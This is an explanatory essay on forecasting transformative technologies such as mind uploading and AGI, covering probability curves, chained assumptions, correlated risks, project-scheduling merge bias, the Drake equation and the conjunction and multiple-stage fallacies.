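# Why forecasts of transformative change by a fixed date are hard to make credible

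## What a forecast with a date attached claims

A dated forecast is a claim that a named event will happen by a named date, with a probability the forecaster states or leaves the audience to infer. Weather services make such claims every day and find out by the next evening whether they were right. Forecasts of transformative technologies (machines as intelligent as people, cheap fusion power, human minds running on computers) have the same form, but the dates are decades or centuries away and the events have never happened, so there are no past cases to count. The forecaster has to argue from assumptions about science, the price of computing and energy, and whether the institutions doing the work will last long enough to finish it.

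The claim that human minds will be uploaded to computers within a few centuries includes a loosely defined event and an even looser date, but no probability, as is normal for public forecasts of this kind. The omission matters because a speaker who thinks the odds are slightly better than even and a speaker who is 99% sure could both make this claim, but only the second would be badly wrong if it turned out false.

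### "Ever" and "when"

Write T for the date on which the event first happens. A complete dated forecast is then a curve,

F(t) = P(T ≤ t),

which gives, for every date t, the probability that the event has happened by then. The curve can't fall as t grows, because anything that has happened by 2100 has also happened by 2200. Most published forecasts supply one point on it. A denial supplies a point too: someone who is 95% confident that uploading will not exist by 2100 holds that F(2100) = 0.05. Predictions and denials are numbers on the same curve, and they need the same sort of support.

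The event may also never happen. In that case T is infinite by convention, and the curve levels off somewhere below 1. It helps to pull the two questions apart:

F(t) = p × G(t).

Here p is the probability that the event ever happens, and G(t) is the conditional probability that it has happened by date t, given that it happens at some time. People often quote a date from G as though it came from F.

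Suppose three forecasters think about uploading and the year 2150 (the numbers are invented).

| | Ever happens (p) | By 2150, if ever (G) | By 2150 (F) | After 2150 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 50% | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Second | 30% | 50% | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Third | 50% | 90% | 45% | 5% | 50% |

Supposing that uploading happens at all, the first two forecasters both give it even odds of arriving by 2150, so they share a median date. Yet the first thinks uploading very likely, and the second thinks it will probably never exist. Without that supposition, the first forecaster's median moves to a little after 2150, when G reaches about 56% (0.5 divided by 0.9). The second has no median date, because the probability that forecaster gives to uploading having arrived never reaches one half.

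Conversely, the third row shows that agreement at a single date is weak evidence that two people hold the same view. The first and third forecasters both put the chance of an upload by 2150 at 45%. If 2150 passes without one, the first will still expect an upload, while the third will have nearly given up.

### What uploading is

Uploading means moving or copying a person's mind to a computer by emulating that person's brain. A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, made from a scan, that reproduces the brain's functions one for one. Technicians would first have to preserve the brain in enough detail, then scan it to record which neurons connect to which (the complete wiring diagram is called a connectome) and whatever else about each connection turns out to matter. Software would turn all this into a working model, and a computer would run the model and supply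 it with sensations. Notebookcheck's *Mind uploading*, a news article from June 2025, reports that the model would have to include 86 billion neurons and trillions of synapses (the junctions between neurons) and follow changes in both over time. The article adds that a mind cut off from all sensory input might collapse, so the simulation would need to include even a heartbeat and the feeling of breathing.

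Philosophers dispute whether the result would be the same person or a duplicate. The definition here includes copying, so a forecaster who uses it needs to address that dispute only if the forecast also promises immortality.

### Three centuries of disagreement, or more

The best-known date for uploading is 2045, from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. According to BioEdge's *Mind the gap*, a short piece from about 2015, he believes people will be able to upload their brains by then. But Kurzweil has mostly used 2045 for a different event, the Singularity, his name for a merger of human and machine intelligence that transforms society. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) traces the date in his 2005 book of that title largely to an extrapolation of computer hardware and a guess at how much computation it would take to disrupt society. A date derived this way is weak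 evidence of when anyone could scan a brain.

His 2024 sequel separates the events, but not by much. Penguin, its publisher, ties 2045 to connecting living brains directly with AI, an interface that leaves the original brain in use. A review of the sequel, *New Book*, gives the early 2040s as his date for uploading an entire brain. When the host of the technology conference COSM asked him how far off collecting everything in a person's brain was, he said the 2030s. The headline year has changed less than the event attached to it. He told the radio programme Science Friday that he was "sticking with" 2045 for the Singularity, although Nautilus notes that the new book puts it "some time in the 2040s".

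Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, responded to optimists about uploading in the *New York Times* in October 2015. His "wild guess" was that a connectome the size of a human brain would take "centuries". He thinks a connectome falls far short of a mind, and he suggests that a civilisation "perhaps thousands or even millions of years from now" might be able to upload one. Readers often take his essay to mean that uploading itself could take centuries. BioEdge says this under its headline, though the passage it quotes applies the word only to the connectome.

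The blog post *We'll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) overstates Miller's position when it summarises him as arguing that uploading "ain't gonna happen". *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think*, a reply from the Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes research on preserving brains, quotes him as seeing no reason in principle why emulation "could not someday, in the very far future, be achieved". In the notation above, Miller allows a p well above zero and spreads G over an enormous stretch of time, while the blogger's paraphrase sets p to zero. Miller's essay has therefore yielded three forecasts: centuries, perhaps millions of years, and never.

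Other forecasts fall in between. The philosopher David Chalmers told Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* that the issues around uploading would become practical "sometime in the next century or so". The Brain Preservation Foundation compares emulation to a moon shot that would take decades of heavy spending. Its optimism depends on continued exponential improvement in computing, continued funding for neuroscience, and the brain being noisy and redundant enough that a model can ignore individual molecules. Dobromir Rahnev, a cognitive scientist, calls 2045 unrealistic, and Notebookcheck reports his own estimate in two versions that a hurried reader would confuse. According to the article's text, uploading will not be feasible for *at least* another 100 to 200 years, which puts a ceiling on F for the coming century. According to the picture caption, it could become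 a reality *within* the next 100 to 200 years, which suggests that F could be substantial by about 2225.

### A denial is also a chain of assumptions

An online argument about cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them) that began in January 2014 turned to the same subject. One participant found brain emulations "extremely plausible" and thought it artificial to suppose that nobody would ever build them. The other thought that for at least a few centuries people would most likely remain biological and live only on Earth, except perhaps for a few outposts in the solar system that depended on Earth.

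The second position sounds like the cautious one, the one that assumes nothing. But its author gave his reasons, and they amount to quite a list:

- Emulation is far beyond current technology, as the state of the big brain-simulation projects of the time showed, and there may be obstacles nobody has noticed yet.
- Growth in computing power will run into physical limits and stall within a few decades.
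- No new kind of hardware will rescue it, or at any rate one should discount the chance.
- Even if a few emulations exist, they may never become cheap enough for whole populations, partly because brains use energy so much more efficiently than computers do.
- No breakthrough will make energy or other scarce resources hugely more abundant.
- Settling space will be slow and costly, and other stars may stay out of reach for good.
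- Nothing like a runaway explosion of machine intelligence will overturn the rest.

The forecast depends on a chain of assumptions, though perhaps not all of them must hold. If computing stalls early enough, the price of energy hardly matters to uploading. The sceptic also has a logical advantage, because uploading by any one route requires every step on that route to succeed, so a single failed step is enough to block it. But for his forecast to come true, every route must stay blocked for the whole of "a few centuries", including routes that nobody in 2014 had thought of. His first reason is the weakest support for this, because the state of brain simulation in 2014 is decent evidence about 2030 but very thin evidence about 2300.

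The other participant gave no date and stated fewer assumptions, though he did not necessarily make fewer. His claim that emulation was extremely plausible assumed that a computer can reproduce a brain's functions, that a scan can capture enough detail, that computers will at some point be powerful enough, and that people will still want to do it and be able to pay for it. He also said that he probably gave more credence than his opponent to extreme scenarios of machine intelligence, and he expected humanity to find room to expand because so much of the universe would stay unused for billions of years. When the sceptic raised the energy efficiency of brains, he agreed that this was a more plausible objection than distance from current technology.

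Both men's forecasts also depended on civilisation surviving. The sceptic listed collapse and even human extinction among the pessimistic possibilities. Extinction would falsify the claim that "people will remain biological" and end emulation research.

The two disagreed less than their tone suggests. One was objecting to the word "never", but the other had only said "not for a few centuries". The first was talking about whether the change would ever happen (p), and the second about whether it would happen by around 2300 (F), so someone could hold both opinions without contradiction. They also had different events in mind.

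### Which event?

"Uploading" can refer to at least four events: a laboratory runs one emulation of one person, emulation becomes affordable to ordinary people, billions of emulations are running, or society changes because of them. A date for the first emulation is not a date for the change in society, and an argument against billions of emulations may not apply to a single one in a laboratory.

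Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, meet the same problem with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define mainly as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They separate three stages. Capability existence is the first time a system with the capability exists, probably inside the organisation that built it. Operational deployment is the point at which people have worked the capability into widely used products or routines, before broad effects on society appear. Societal transformation onset is the point at which the effects become measurable in productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on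 jobs until 2045 may both be correct. (The choice of event also moves survey answers by decades.)

The stages carry over to uploading fairly well. A single emulation corresponds to capability existence. It requires adequate neuroscience, preservation and scanning that work on a human brain, one sufficiently large computer, and a sponsor willing to pay nearly any price. Computing does not have to be cheap. A single emulation also requires an agreed way to tell whether it has worked, which could be hard to establish. Sarma and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can settle whether an AI system has broad real-world capabilities, and testing whether a program is a particular person's mind is hardly easier.

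Affordable emulation belongs to the deployment stage, and it adds economic and legal conditions. The cost of scanning a brain and running it year after year has to fall a long way, governments have to permit the procedure, and enough people have to want it. Running billions of emulations is also deployment, but on a far larger scale. It would require enough chip factories and power stations, possibly resources from beyond Earth, and a political order stable enough to build and maintain all of it for generations. Much of the 2014 sceptic's argument was about this scale. He allowed that someone might emulate a few human brains, and he thought emulation more probable in a world that already had radical life extension, because it would be an obvious way to extend life. But he doubted that the technology would scale to billions, let alone to the trillions that the economist Robin Hanson has predicted.

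Each of these versions includes the one before it, so a forecaster who thinks a later version in the list is more likely than an earlier one by the same date has made a mistake. For example, billions of emulations can't be running before the first one runs, so the probability of billions by any date t can be no higher than the probability of one by t.

Transformation is harder to place in the order. It also requires that emulations do something of consequence, such as work, research or government, and that institutions let them. But it may not require billions of emulations. A few thousand copies of very able scientists might change a society before anyone else could afford uploading, though as many copies of retired millionaires might change very little.

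It is hard to say how long the gaps between stages would last, and the precedents differ. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption. They contrast this with the chatbot ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and suggest that very capable AI systems might shorten the gaps by helping with their own deployment. The contrast is weakened because the ChatGPT figure measures adoption, while the electrification figure measures economic effect. An emulation would have something in common with both cases. As software, it would cost almost nothing to copy, but each running copy would need its own share of computing hardware and power. If a single emulation filled a supercomputer, a second could not run until another supercomputer was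 available.

The two men in the cryonics thread could therefore both be right. A laboratory could run the first emulation in, say, 2140, and nearly everyone could still be biological and living on Earth in 2300.

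## How assumptions combine into one probability and one date

Neither man in the cryonics thread put numbers on his assumptions. If they had, each would have needed to combine half a dozen probabilities into one and then derive a date from it. Multiplying them together, the obvious method, gives the right answer only under conditions that technology forecasts seldom meet.

### Multiplying along a chain

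On the route most people have in mind, uploading requires a sufficiently detailed scan of a human brain (call this A), the knowledge to turn such a scan into working software (B) and a computer that can run it (C). The probability of having all three by, say, 2150 is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

By the chain rule, the probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B in a world where A has happened. The rule holds for any events, and it extends to longer lists if the forecaster conditions each new step on all the earlier ones. A world that has scanned a whole human brain by 2150 has probably spent heavily on neuroscience for decades and avoided collapse, so B may be much more likely there than it looks today. The forecaster can drop the conditions and multiply the plain probabilities only if the events are independent,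 meaning that news of one gives no information about the others.

A long chain of assumptions requires high confidence in each step. Ten steps at 90% each have a joint probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. For the conclusion to reach 90%, each of ten equal steps needs to be about 99% probable, and few people know anything about the 22nd century with that much confidence. A chain also can't be more probable than its least probable step, so a single 20% step limits the whole forecast to 20% or less.

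Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, used the chain rule to estimate the probability that, by 2043, AI will be deployed at scale and able to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. They split this event into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, given the earlier ones. The technical steps were suitable algorithms (60%), a way for the systems to learn faster than humans do (40%), running costs below $25 an hour (16%), cheap and capable robots (60%) and a huge expansion of chip and power production (46%). The other five steps were avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), delay caused by AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and severe economic depression (95%). Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%.

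Laying out the chain this way lets a reader see which numbers matter. Someone who thinks nothing will derail the project can set the last five steps to 100%, and the answer is still only about 1%. Making only the $25 step certain raises it to 2.5%, the largest increase from changing any one of the ten steps.

In their estimates, success at the early steps makes some later steps more likely and others less likely. They expect a world on track for AGI to build chip factories and power stations far faster than today's world does, so their 46% is well above the figure they would give without that condition. But they also expect AGI to make war and heavy regulation more likely, as governments react to a rival's lead or to public alarm. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they say they checked for missing routes and for probabilities that were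 not truly conditional.

### When steps share a cause

Suppose a forecast requires five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the probability that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

But suppose instead that the steps depend on something in the background. In a favourable world (long peace, steady growth, generous research budgets) each step has a 95% chance. In an unfavourable world each has 65%. The forecaster gives even odds to the two worlds, so each step taken alone still has an 80% chance. The joint probability is now

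½ × 0.95⁵ + ½ × 0.65⁵ = ½ × 77% + ½ × 12% = 44%.

The background condition is a common cause, and it raises the answer by a third without changing the probability of any single step considered alone. The chain rule gives the same 44% if the forecaster conditions each step on the success of the earlier ones. The first step has an 80% chance. Its success is mild evidence that the world is the favourable one, so the second has an 83% chance, and the next three have 85%, 88% and 90%. After four successes, the probability of the favourable world has risen from 50% to 82%. A forecaster who uses 80% for all five steps ignores this evidence.

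If each of the five assumptions is 80% likely, the probability that all five hold can be anywhere from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if the steps always succeed or fail together. It is zero if no two failures ever coincide, because each failure then takes up a separate 20% of the possibilities, and the five together account for all of them. The joint probability could be close to zero if the steps competed for one research budget, so that spending more on scanning left less for computing.

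For uploading, I would guess that most of the dependence, at least among the technical steps, makes them more likely to succeed together. Very capable AI, for example, might speed up microscopy, modelling and chip design.

A long war or an economic collapse would delay all the steps at once. But visible progress towards uploading may make the political steps less likely, if it leads governments to restrict uploading.

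### More than one route

A chain gives the probability of one route, but the event may have several. Researchers might slice and scan a preserved brain, image a living one with some future instrument, or fit a model to decades of recordings from one person. Suppose each of these routes has a 33% chance of working. Adding the three figures gives 99%, which is too high because it counts more than once every future in which two or three routes work. If the routes are independent, all three fail with probability 0.67³, or 30%, so at least one succeeds with probability 70%.

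That 70% assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that every route needs a computer powerful enough to run a model of a whole brain, that the chance of having one in time is 50%, and that each route has an independent 66% chance once the computer exists. Each route still has a 33% chance overall, but the probability that at least one succeeds falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.34³), or 48%. Adding more routes that need the same computer can't raise it above 50%.

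The effect of a common cause is less obvious when it affects every step. Suppose each of the three routes has five steps, and all fifteen depend on whether we are in the favourable or the unfavourable world from the earlier example.

| | One route | At least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| All steps independent | 33% | 70% |
| Common cause, handled correctly | 44% | 65% |
| Common cause within routes, ignored between them | 44% | 83% |

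The common cause makes each route more likely to succeed but the event as a whole slightly less likely, because the routes now tend to fail together. The last row shows a mistake that a careful forecaster could easily make, which is to correct each route's probability for the common cause and then combine the routes as if they were independent.

Engineers face the same problem with backup systems. If ten backup units each fail 1% of the time, independently, the probability that all ten fail together is 10⁻²⁰. But if one failure in a hundred comes from something that disables every unit at once, such as a design flaw, the probability is about 10⁻⁴, which is 10¹⁶ times higher. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission concludes from operating experience and risk assessments that these common-cause failures contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems in commercial nuclear plants.

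A costlier example comes from finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks pooled loans and sold the pools in slices, the safest of which would lose money only if many loans defaulted together. Coval, Jurek and Stafford show that most of these securities could have earned their high ratings only if the rating agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of default risk and of how strongly defaults were correlated. In *Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) partly blame statistical models that did not account for how economy-wide conditions can cause many borrowers to default at once. They describe their evidence on this point as anecdotal, but the mechanism is the one in the table.

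Someone who is 95% confident that uploading won't exist by 2150, and who recognises three independent routes to it, has to give each route less than a 2% chance, which is a strong claim about three different research programmes. A shared bottleneck makes the denial much easier to defend, since one good argument that computers will stall far short of what any emulation needs would block all the routes at once. The 2014 sceptic made this kind of argument about physical limits to computing.

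### The latest date and the earliest

So far the date has stayed fixed. To get a whole curve, the forecaster has to repeat the calculation for every date, and there is a shortcut. If an event needs several parts, it can happen only when the last of them is ready, so its date is the latest of their dates. If any one of several routes will do, its date is the earliest of theirs. Write F₁(t), F₂(t) and F₃(t) for the probabilities that each part or route is ready by date t. When they are independent,

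all three needed: F(t) = F₁(t) × F₂(t) × F₃(t)

any one enough: F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₁(t)) × (1 − F₂(t)) × (1 − F₃(t)).

Three parts that each have even odds of being ready by 2100 are all ready by then with probability 12.5%. Here is what happens at other dates if all three have the same (invented) curve:

| Date | Each one ready | All three ready | At least one ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2060 | 21% | 1% | 51% |
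| 2100 | 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 2150 | 79% | 49% | 99% |
| 2200 | 90% | 73% | 99.9% |

Every component has a median date of 2100. The median date for the event is a little after 2150 if it needs all of them, and just before 2060 if it needs only one. So two people could agree about every component and still differ by about ninety years on the event, only because one thinks it needs all the components and the other thinks any one is enough.

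Real technologies can have several possible routes, each needing several parts. A route is complete when its last part arrives, and the event happens when the first route is complete. If an upload has three possible routes, each with three parts of its own, and every part independently has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, the chance of an upload by then is 33%. Some parts may never arrive. If an event needs three parts, and each independently has a 90% chance of ever existing, the event's probability levels off at 73%, however late the date.

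Reliability engineers use both formulas for breakdowns. NIST's *Weibull*, part of a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers machines that fail when the first component fails and machines with enough redundancy to run until the last one does. It treats competing causes of failure as independent, like runners in a race who aren't allowed to look at each other. In research, progress on one part or route can affect the others. Money tends to move from finished parts to whatever is still missing, so the last part is ready sooner. Funders may also drop other routes when one seems to be winning, which leaves fewer alternatives if the favourite fails.

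### Merge bias

Project planners learned about the latest-date rule the hard way. In the late 1950s a team working on the US Navy's Polaris missile published the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT, which became one of the most popular scheduling methods. The planner gives an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration for each activity, and PERT turns these into an average:

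(optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) / 6.

The planner then finds the critical path, which is the sequence of activities whose average durations add up to the longest total. That total is the expected duration of the project.

Adding average durations works for a single sequence of activities, but it fails when several sequences run in parallel and all must finish before the next step can start. Ballesteros-Pérez (2017) illustrates this with dice in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics*. If one throw represents the duration of one activity, the average is 3.5, and two activities in a row take 7 on average. But if the two run in parallel and the next activity can't start until both have finished, the wait is the higher of the two throws, which averages about 4.5. With ten in parallel, the chance that at least one throw is a six is 84%.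 This effect is called merge bias. PERT's inventors admitted in their original paper that it made their expected times "always too small".

MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964), in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, examined PERT's possible sources of error one at a time. According to Ballesteros-Pérez, they found that the shape of each activity's probability distribution hardly mattered. The serious error came from merging paths and disappeared only when one path was clearly longer than all the others.

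Hulett (2000), in *Project schedule risk analysis*, describes a project that starts on 1 September and has three identical paths of five activities each. PERT predicts a finish on 21 September, which is about right for any single path, with a 45% chance of finishing by then. The chance that all three finish by then is 0.45³, or 9%. In Hulett's simulation, the average finish for the whole project moved to 24 September. This three-day delay, an example of merge bias, came entirely from having to wait for the slowest path, not from a mistake about any activity. Hulett notes that the multiplication assumes independent paths. If bad weather delayed all three equally, there would be little or no merge bias.

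Large projects have far more than three paths. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, describes a Coast Guard ship whose builders were most worried about a milestone with 57 converging predecessors. The task was already five days behind, and nobody had done a schedule risk analysis. If each predecessor had a 99% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the chance of reaching the milestone on time would have been 56%.

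A forecast of uploading that takes its date from one component makes a more extreme version of the PERT error, because it ignores the other paths. Kurzweil's dates rely heavily on computing. If computing has a 90% chance of being ready by 2045 and scanning has a 10% chance, the chance of having both is at most 10%, and better evidence about computing can't raise that limit. GAO's *Path Convergence* tells planners to check the slack in each converging activity, which is how much delay it can absorb before it holds up the next event. A component that will almost certainly be ready decades early barely affects the date, so forecasters should focus on the components that could plausibly come last.

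Some steps can proceed in parallel, but others can't begin until earlier ones end. For example, nobody can debug an emulation of a human brain before one has been built. The durations of such steps add, so a forecaster who takes the latest of several separately estimated dates will predict too early a date unless each estimate already allows for the wait.

### What single best guesses leave out

Most of these calculations use a single number for each assumption, often a best guess by a forecaster who has little idea what the number should be. The search for life on other planets provides the clearest example of what a single number can hide.

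In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, with so many stars in the galaxy, we see no sign of anybody else. The puzzle (the Fermi paradox) looks sharpest when one multiplies out the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

The Drake equation gives N, the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, as the product of seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, the fraction of those on which life begins, the fraction of those that develop intelligence, the fraction of intelligent civilisations we could detect, and the average number of years for which they remain detectable. People have usually used a single best guess for each factor. Many get an N in the hundreds or millions, and then wonder why we haven't found any other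 civilisations.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) replaced each best guess with a probability distribution, a range of possible values weighted by plausibility. Their toy example multiplies nine unknown factors to get the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2 with equal probability. Using the best guess of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range and multiplied the draws. The galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

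Both versions give an average of 100 civilisations and a one-in-a-billion chance at any single star. The version with best guesses treats each of the 100 billion stars as an independent chance, but all the stars share the same unknown values for the nine factors. If several of those values are very small, civilisations are scarce everywhere at once.

For the real equation they did this in two ways. First they collected published estimates of each factor, drew one at random for each, multiplied them, and repeated. The values of N had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% fell below 1, which they take as roughly the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Then they used their own distributions, including an extremely wide one for the origin of life. This gave N a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32, with a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are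 alone in the observable universe. The mean can be in the tens of millions even when the galaxy is about as likely as not to be empty, because a minority of enormous values dominates the mean.

The size of this effect depends on judgement. The paper's distribution for the rate at which life begins has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, and someone who thinks that is far too wide and uses a narrower one will get a smaller chance of an empty galaxy. The first method didn't use that distribution and still gave a 30% chance. The main analysis also treats the factors as uncorrelated, though tests of two possible correlations found modest effects.

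*A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (2020) treats L, the lifetime of civilisations, as the key factor, because the volume of space that a civilisation can influence grows with the cube of its lifetime. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2021) doubts that more work on the Drake equation will help anyone search, and notes that the equation was meant to guide thinking, not to produce an answer. The same seems true of most chains of assumptions about the far future, including those about uploading.

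When a dated forecast rests on a single chain of steps, uncertainty about each step's probability doesn't change the result, as long as doubts about different steps are unrelated. If a forecaster finds a 50% and a 90% chance equally plausible for a step, the step has a 70% chance, and 70% is the right number to use in the chain.

Many attempts are less likely to produce a success if they all face the same unknown difficulty. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 3% chance, have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. But if the true chance is equally likely to be 6% or zero for all of them, because the approach may not work, the probability of at least one success is 50%. A forecaster who says that uploading is bound to happen because so many laboratories will try has used the first calculation where the second may apply.

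Multiplying best guesses can create false confidence about when a threshold will be reached. Suppose the computing power a brain emulation needs is the product of three independent quantities, each equally likely to be ten times its best guess or a tenth of it. Suppose also that affordable computing power grows tenfold every twenty years, and that the best guesses together imply it will be sufficient in 2100. Then the real date is 2040 or 2160 with probability 12.5% each, and 2080 or 2120 with probability 37.5% each. Someone who used only the best guesses would be certain of having the computer by 2110, when the chance is only 50%. Sandberg has used Monte Carlo simulation to estimate when brain emulation will arrive, for much the same reason.

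Allowing for a wider range of values can raise a probability as well as lower it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computers were about five orders of magnitude less efficient than brains, and expected hardware to improve by no more than about two within fifteen years. If AGI needed as much computation as a brain, it would miss their $25 target by a wide margin on those figures, and the step would get a probability near zero. But they were very unsure how much computation AGI needs, and gave only an 80% chance that the amount is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction. Combining the distributions gave the step a probability of 16%.

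## When a list of necessary steps misleads

A list of steps can make the same forecast of uploading look too likely to some readers and too unlikely to others. People who read the list as a story tend to find it too believable, and may even commit the conjunction fallacy by thinking the whole story more likely than one of its parts. People who give each step a probability and multiply can get an answer that is far too low, because they set the probabilities too low or because the event didn't need every step on the list. This is called the multiple-stage fallacy.

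### Why a detailed story feels likely

The best-known demonstration of the conjunction fallacy comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), in which 142 students were given a description of a fictitious woman called Linda. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to say whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% picked the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more probable.

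The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed the plain option to say that Linda is a bank teller whether or not she is a feminist. In a new group, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller more likely. When another group was asked which description they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the longer one. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better, but 36% still made the mistake.

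Other psychologists have attributed part of the effect to how people understand such questions in ordinary conversation. That explanation works less well for an experiment in which students could bet on a sequence of colours turning up somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most preferred GRGRRR to RGRRR, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can't appear without it. The instructions never mentioned probability, and 65% of those playing for a real $25 made this choice.

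Tversky and Kahneman think people answer these questions by judging resemblance. Linda resembles a feminist but not a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the match while lowering the probability. The die is mostly green, and the longer sequence has a higher proportion of green, so it resembles the die more closely. When they left out the personality sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone ranked the combination as less likely than either part.

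Medical training did little to prevent this error. The researchers gave 103 internists short case histories, such as one of a woman with a blood clot in the lung, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. In such a patient, shortness of breath is typical and partial paralysis is very unusual. Across five cases, an average of 91% of the internists ranked the combination of a typical and an unusual symptom as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

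For technology forecasts, the most relevant experiments are those in which the extra detail is a cause. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the probability of events in the following year. One group's average estimate (a geometric mean) for a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was 0.14%. Another group's average for a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension was 0.47%. Students made a similar error when they gave a 2.2% probability to a flood drowning more than 1,000 people anywhere in North America and 3.1% to such a flood following an earthquake in California.

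Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred than to judge how likely both are. People start with the easier estimate, which is too high for the combination, and don't lower it enough. Asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of respondents thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. Only 29% made the equivalent mistake when the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, a change that left each fact as likely as before but removed the link between them.

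In the Istanbul experiment nobody saw both versions, so we can't tell from the results which estimate was wrong. The group that considered only a suspension may not have thought of a crisis over Poland, and the group that read about Poland may have learned of a real way a suspension could happen, in which case the lower estimate was the worse one.

Someone who gives 5% to "AI will design a scanner for living brains, and a laboratory will use it to upload somebody by 2120" but only 2% to "somebody will be uploaded by 2120" has to lower the 5% or raise the 2%. It helps to imagine 100 possible futures and count how many fit each description, because people make the conjunction error much less often when they count cases.

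*Conjunction Fallacy*, an online essay about these experiments, asks readers how many details their favourite futurists add to their predictions. The warning is fair when the details are part of the claim, but offering the scanner only as an example of how uploading might happen doesn't make the claim less probable.

### Judging by the parts

People also misjudge the probability of a long list of events when it isn't presented as a story. In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between two gambles, one depending on a single event and the other on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of a compound event to be closer to the probabilities of its parts than it is. They overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

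Suppose a plan has seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success. The chance that all seven succeed is only 48%. If an event can happen by any of seven independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 52%. The event is more likely than the plan, but anyone who judges each list by its typical entry will think the plan is more likely.

This bias favours optimistic plans. Tversky and Kahneman point out that when people judge by scenarios, a plan's success, which follows from a sequence of likely steps, looks more probable than an equally probable failure, which could come about in many unlikely ways. An uploading enthusiast who describes preservation, scanning, modelling and computing in turn, each quite plausible, benefits from this bias even without intending to. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects it, but people also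 make mistakes when they estimate those probabilities.

### Six stages to a nomination

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, known for his accurate forecasts of American elections, estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki article on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* gives the product of six 50% chances as 0.0156, or a little under 2%.

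Trump won the nomination. That alone doesn't refute the 2% forecast, since events with a 2% chance do happen, but the forecast had already gone wrong before he won. By late March 2016 he had passed four of the six stages. If his odds at each of the last two were still even, he had a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

The market's figure, if it was right, also changes what the original answer should have been. Keep Silver's even odds for the first four stages, so that Trump has a 1 in 16 chance of passing them all, and then use 75% for the rest. The result is 4.7%, about three times Silver's figure, without any extra optimism about the early stages. (This is a rough check, because by March the markets knew much more about Trump than that he had passed four stages.)

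Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver later called his early forecasts overconfident and blamed the lack of a statistical model, although he also noted that a single event is a poor test of a probability. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, discusses Silver's further claim that he should have started from 10–12%. An average of 69% per stage gives a total of 11%. Few people could say from experience whether a candidate's chance of surviving "heightened scrutiny" is nearer 50% or 69%, but raising the estimate from 50% to 69% at all six stages multiplies the total by about seven.

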